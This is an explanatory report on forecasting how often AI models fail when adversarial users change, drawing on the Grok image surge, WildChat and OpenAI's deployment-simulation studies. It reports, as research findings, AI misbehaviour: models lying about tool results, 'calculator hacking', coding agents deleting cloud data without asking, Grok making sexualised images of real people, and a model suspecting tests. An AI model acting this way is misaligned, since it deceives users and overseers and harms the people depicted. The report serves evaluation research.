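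| Dec 29 to Jan 8 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | A sexualised man, woman or child | 65% of images |
| Dec 31 to Jan 8 | The New York Times | A sexualised woman | At least 41% of images |
| Jan 13 to 14 | AI Forensics | A person in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
| Feb 19 to Mar 27 | Delft University of Technology | A sexualised image of a real person, made on request | About 3% of conversations with an image |

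The first figure, 53%, comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. It covers 20,000 images from eight days, the last two of which fall within the surge. Bouchaud gives no breakdown by day, and Grok was making far more images by then, so those two days may have supplied much of the sample. The figure therefore doesn't show how common sexualised images were before the surge, or whether their share of images changed. Even if that share stayed the same, requests for sexualised images probably rose as a share of everything people asked Grok for.

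Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the messages mentioning Grok asked for an image. As a rough illustration, suppose Grok wrote three text replies for every image before the surge, or about 935,000 text replies in nine days, and that the number of text replies then stayed the same. If half the images were sexualised throughout, sexualised images would have risen from 12.5% of Grok's output to about 41%. Text requests probably increased too, which would make the rise smaller.

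AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the only before-and-after comparison that uses the same definition throughout. The share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% in two weeks. The users also changed, as accounts with paid verification went from producing 22% of the images before the first restriction to nearly all of them afterwards.

These figures count images that Grok made, not requests, so they omit any request it refused. The fall to below 10% could mean that people stopped asking, that Grok refused more often, or both. Some users may also have moved to Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues report that the restrictions did not apply. Nobody has published a count of how many did.

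It is also unclear when these requests became adversarial. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users didn't have to get around any safeguard. Once X had forbidden such images, the same request became an attempt to make Grok break its rules. A new rule can therefore raise the adversarial share immediately, even if users behave as before.

In the Delft study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) analysed 50,041 public conversations from after both restrictions in which Grok had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of them (5.3%) as cases where Grok had fulfilled a request for a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 (3.05% of all the conversations). Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

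The daily share varied, reaching slightly above 6%. The sample had about 1,350 conversations on an average day, so random variation around a constant 3% share would usually have stayed between about 2% and 4%. A few busy users may explain some of the variation. Of the 839 users with confirmed cases, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. Without those nine, the overall share would have been about 2.4%.

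This 3% includes only images of real people that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise, while the 53% and 65% from the turn of the year include any picture of someone in swimwear. The difference therefore doesn't show that abuse had almost disappeared. Fontana and colleagues decline to infer a trend because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

### A year in which users changed little

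In one case, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian found that users apparently stayed the same when the model changed. They tracked WildChat month by month, again using Cliff's delta and treating values within 0.15 of zero as negligible.

In June 2023 the model's replies became less toxic, with a delta of −0.217. Creo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's updates to the models around that time. The improvement lasted, apart from a small rise in toxicity in the final month. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages showed no lasting trend, with average changes of −0.04 and −0.025. If users did carry on as before, a developer who had replayed May's conversations with the updated models would have forecast the improvement roughly correctly.

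Creo and colleagues conclude that models are getting safer while users' attempts to attack them stay much the same, so attackers and defenders are not in an arms race.

User toxicity rose and fell over the year without moving far in either direction, but it was less steady than its average suggests. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.18, so at least some must have exceeded the 0.15 that the researchers treat as negligible.

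Cliff's delta can also be small when the adversarial share changes a lot. Creo and colleagues aimed to take two-thirds of their sample from conversations with toxic user messages, to have enough of them to study. If the number of toxic conversations doubled in one month while the number of ordinary ones stayed the same, the toxic part of that month's sample would rise from 67% to 80%. That gives a delta of about 0.13, which could count as negligible.

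WildChat's users also had little reason to react to a model update. They were using a free research website, and a routine update probably attracted much less attention than the launch of a new product. Many of the toxic messages were requests for sexual content, and the people sending them may not have known or cared which version they were using.

The results from WildChat and Grok are compatible if the adversarial share is fairly steady most of the time and jumps when something draws people's attention. That is an inference from two very different services, one for text and the other for images. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues directly measured the shift in everyday ChatGPT traffic between GPT-5 releases. But a publicised jailbreak could multiply a stratum that makes up 0.5% of traffic while barely changing the traffic as a whole.

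### Reporting a range

A developer who can't predict how attackers will react can calculate the failure rate for several plausible weights and report the range. In the invented example, suppose w could be anywhere from 0.25% to 1% after the release, and r_a anywhere from 5% (if nobody switches methods) to 20% (if everybody does). The overall failure rate is then between about 0.02% and 0.21%.

The true rate is much more likely to fall within this range than to match the single forecast of 0.035%, but the range is much less useful. Its upper end is about nine times its lower end, and it includes the old model's rate of 0.11%, so the developer can no longer say whether the new version will fail less often than the old one.

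Evidence from earlier releases can narrow the range. If w had stayed between 0.4% and 0.7% after each of them, and at most half of the adversarial traffic had moved to a method that still worked, the range would be about 0.03% to 0.10%. The whole range is below the old rate, so the developer could expect an improvement without knowing its exact size. However, a few quiet releases are weak evidence of what would happen after a surge like Grok's.

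A developer who wants to release a model also has a reason to leave unfavourable weights out of the range. Fixing the range before running the tests would make this harder. Publishing the failure rate for each stratum would too, since readers could then put in their own weights.

Reporting a range loses almost no precision for some failures. In the earlier example of fabricated facts, a twentyfold increase in w barely changed the overall rate. The range is wide only when adversarial users make the model fail far more often than other users do, and in those cases a single number would be misleading.

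After the release, the developer can audit new traffic every week and replace the assumed weights with measured ones. Piet and colleagues' results suggest that frequent updates work well when behavior changes gradually. But the updates come too late for the decision to release, and they may lag behind a sudden surge. Grok's image output grew fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, so a weekly audit might have caught the surge only when it was well under way.

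For the release decision itself, a developer can ask how large w would have to be to change the answer. If r* is the highest overall failure rate that the developer will accept, the largest acceptable share is

w* = (r* − r_b) / (r_a − r_b)

Suppose the limit, r*, is 0.1%. If nobody switches methods, r_a is 5% and the adversarial share could rise to about 1.8% before the model exceeded the limit. If half of the adversarial traffic switches, the largest acceptable share is about 0.72%. If all of it switches, the largest acceptable share is 0.45%, which is below the 0.5% the developer started with. Before releasing the model, the developer would need good evidence that some attackers won't find another method.

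## How well does past traffic predict failures in future traffic?

Users' reactions to a new model can make forecasts of its failures less accurate, but the effect was modest in the releases that OpenAI has studied. Williams and colleagues had new ChatGPT models answer messages that people had sent to older ones, and used the failures to forecast how often each new model would fail after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

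### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, giving each message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including that message (the conversation prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
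3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The fraction that fails is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Because the sample is random, the developer doesn't need to estimate the adversarial share, w. If 0.5% of user messages are adversarial, a sample of 200,000 will contain 1,000, give or take 60. Persistent users appear in proportion to the messages they send, which is the right weighting for forecasting failures per reply.

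However, people wrote the hostile messages in the sample for the old model, so the method works only if the content and number of such messages stay about the same after the release.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

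The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

The median error of 1.5× comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a 1.5× error means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is easy to get, because lies about tools are far more common than extremist content with almost any model.

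A harder test is whether the simulation predicts failure rates more accurately than assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The next table shows this comparison for eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
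| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

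The worst prediction miss was for calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right, and it depends mostly on common failures. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. On the 11 kinds of harmful content, where adversarial users matter most, its gains and losses almost cancel out.

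The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only three of the nine steadier categories, because its errors there were often larger than the actual change. Developers can't know in advance which group a category will fall into, but if they assume rates won't change, they'll never foresee a new problem. The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

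Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the test set of deliberately hard prompts. In the 13 cases where both methods covered the same category and the rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times (92%) and the hard prompts 7 times (54%).

The gap between the simulation and the hard prompts is partly due to how Williams and colleagues scored ties. Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model failed any hard prompt on that topic, so the hard prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

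Still, the hard prompts are a poor basis for estimating a rate when a model passes all of them, as GPT-5.4 did on non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and real failure rates of earlier models, which gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 for this perfect score. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, and its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

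### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users changed or because the simulation was unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the users and the model are the same as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and measured failure rates must come from the simulation or chance. The difference between GPT-5.4's failure rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's shows the effect of changing the prefixes.

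Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed it. Tools are another cause, because a web search today may not return what it returned last month. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×.

This is the best evidence that a prevalence weight can carry over from one release to the next. If many more hostile users had arrived with GPT-5.4, or if hostile users had all found a much better jailbreak, GPT-5.4 should have failed far more often on its own conversations than on GPT-5.2's. The comparison also covers some retries, since a message in GPT-5.4's traffic may be a user's second attempt after GPT-5.4 refused the first.

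But 2.5× leaves room for a lot of adaptation. In the earlier invented example, half of the adversarial traffic moved to a method that still worked, and the failure rate was twice the forecast. A shift of that size could have happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 without standing out. In the example's worst case, publicity also doubled the number of attacks, and the failure rate was almost four times the forecast, which would have exceeded the 2.5× limit.

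Traffic also changes while a single model is deployed. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it, although the release mattered more for the largest changes. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during this time, so users weren't the only cause of the variation.

Chance must also explain some of the variation, because the GPT-5.2 sample averages roughly 27,000 conversations a week, and a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times in that many. Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer should probably replay only the most recent traffic, instead of spreading the sample over several months as they did.

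### Forecasting from a public chat log

Outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public log of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but not OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of about three. In the main study's version of this test, on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be much worse. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of theirs were within a factor of about 11 in either direction (1.04 orders of magnitude).

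The largest errors were in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very rare failures may account for much of that figure, because it uses raw ratios, which become enormous when one of the rates is close to zero. Still, WildChat is clearly a poor source for predicting these failures, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

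WildChat's users were anonymous and sent many toxic messages, so its adversarial share probably differs from ChatGPT's. The forecasts may have been reasonably close anyway because two differences offset each other. WildChat may contain more attempts to get forbidden content, but people wrote those attempts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably refuse more of them. The study didn't test this explanation. An error of 3× is about as large as the uncertainty in w that a developer would want to remove.

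### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used the method in several releases since GPT-5.4, but has had trouble checking its forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies from the model would break the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and expected lower rates in real use, where other safeguards also screen the model's replies.

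By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. In the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast only 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. But when it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore very probably came from changes in the measurement rather than the model.

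For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated two models' replies to the same messages and relied on the difference between them, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in harmful responses about mental health. It used a lenient statistical test and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance. The comparison also holds users fixed, so it can show only how the model changed.

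The simulation itself has become more accurate. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for deception and similar misbehavior.

OpenAI also forecasts how its models will behave as coding agents for its own employees. These simulations are harder because an agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files. A second model therefore simulates the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. Williams and colleagues had a judge model try to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

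GPT-5.6 Sol was forecast to take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases similar in size to those forecast when it monitored employees' use of the model.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made it look better behaved. But when OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such signs, the reduction was still about 57%.

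These results provide little evidence about hostile users, since presumably few employees are trying to make the company's own agent misbehave. OpenAI cautions that the results don't directly measure safety outside the company.

### How much of this applies to adversarial users

The ChatGPT samples include some people who were testing the model. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were real or part of an evaluation, and it misclassified 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. Many of these came from users who were informally testing what the model could do or who wanted help with schoolwork. These results don't show whether the samples also include serious attackers.

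The simulation stops after a single reply, so if the new model refuses, no simulated user rewords the request. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. This suggests that retries have little effect on average failure rates, but they could still affect how often attackers succeed. For example, if 0.5% of messages are adversarial, a change in how those conversations unfold will barely affect the overall rate of fabricated facts.

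The samples also leave out a lot of traffic: business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Serious attackers are probably more common in some of these groups than in the samples, because someone planning a crime has a reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, and four in five of the cyberattackers that Anthropic banned had misused its coding agent. But nobody has published a comparison of the adversarial share inside and outside the samples, and business customers may well be less hostile than average.

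The measurements for GPT-5.4 covered 7 to 21 days after its release, so they missed the first week, when curious testers are probably most active. A forecast could be accurate for the second and third weeks but too low for the first.

Some failures are also too rare to appear. OpenAI says its forecasts can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The failures of greatest concern could easily be this rare. If 0.05% of messages asked for help with a weapon and the model gave it 1% of the time, there would be one such failure per 200,000 messages. The study has no separate categories for biological weapons or hacking, although its two categories for wrongdoing may include some of these requests.

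Finally, the models in the study were fairly similar to each other. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. For example, replaying the requests that Grok received in early December would not have forecast the surge in image requests at the end of the month.

Hostile and ordinary users can experience the same update differently, as a case from August 2026 shows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for new versions of the models, describes a test in which simulated adversarial users held long conversations about self-harm. In that test, 3.3% of replies from the model then in use were unsafe, compared with 9.9% from the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new version on live traffic, where users can react to it.

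The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or users like them may be too rare to affect the overall rate. If the test is realistic and such users get, say, 0.1% of all replies, the update would add about 6.6 unsafe replies per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so a large trial should reveal an increase of that size. At 0.01% of replies, the increase would be about 0.7 per 100,000 and much easier to miss. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differ.

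### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. They have not yet tested this, but a hypothetical case shows how it could help with rarer failures.

Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million replies. A random sample of a million replies has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Suppose also that a classifier marks 0.5% of prefixes as risky and that 80% of the failures occur on these. Within the risky group, the failure rate is 1 in 62,500. If the developer draws half of the million replies from that group, that half should contain about eight failures.

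| Group | Share of traffic | Replies simulated | Expected failures | Contribution to the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky prefixes | 0.5% | 500,000 | 8 | 0.8 per 10 million |
| All others | 99.5% | 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 per 10 million, almost certainly missed |

Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an estimate of about 0.8 failures per 10 million. This is slightly too low because the sample of other prefixes would almost certainly contain no failures. To collect 500,000 different risky prefixes, the developer would have to screen 100 million conversations, but it could instead have the model answer each risky prefix several times.

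Oversampling makes the forecast depend on the prevalence weight again. If risky messages rise from 0.5% to 1% of traffic after the release, the true rate will be about 1.8 per 10 million, more than twice the estimate. But oversampling also gives the developer a separate failure rate for risky messages, which makes it possible to recalculate the forecast for any weight without rerunning the model. A simulation based on a random sample gives only the average, so a developer who learned that attacks had doubled would not know how much to raise the forecast.

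Oversampling can't help if the old traffic contains no example of the dangerous request. When a model gains a new ability, people may ask for things that nobody asked its predecessor to do, and replaying more of the old conversations won't show how the model would respond to those requests. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend also investing in other tests for such risks.
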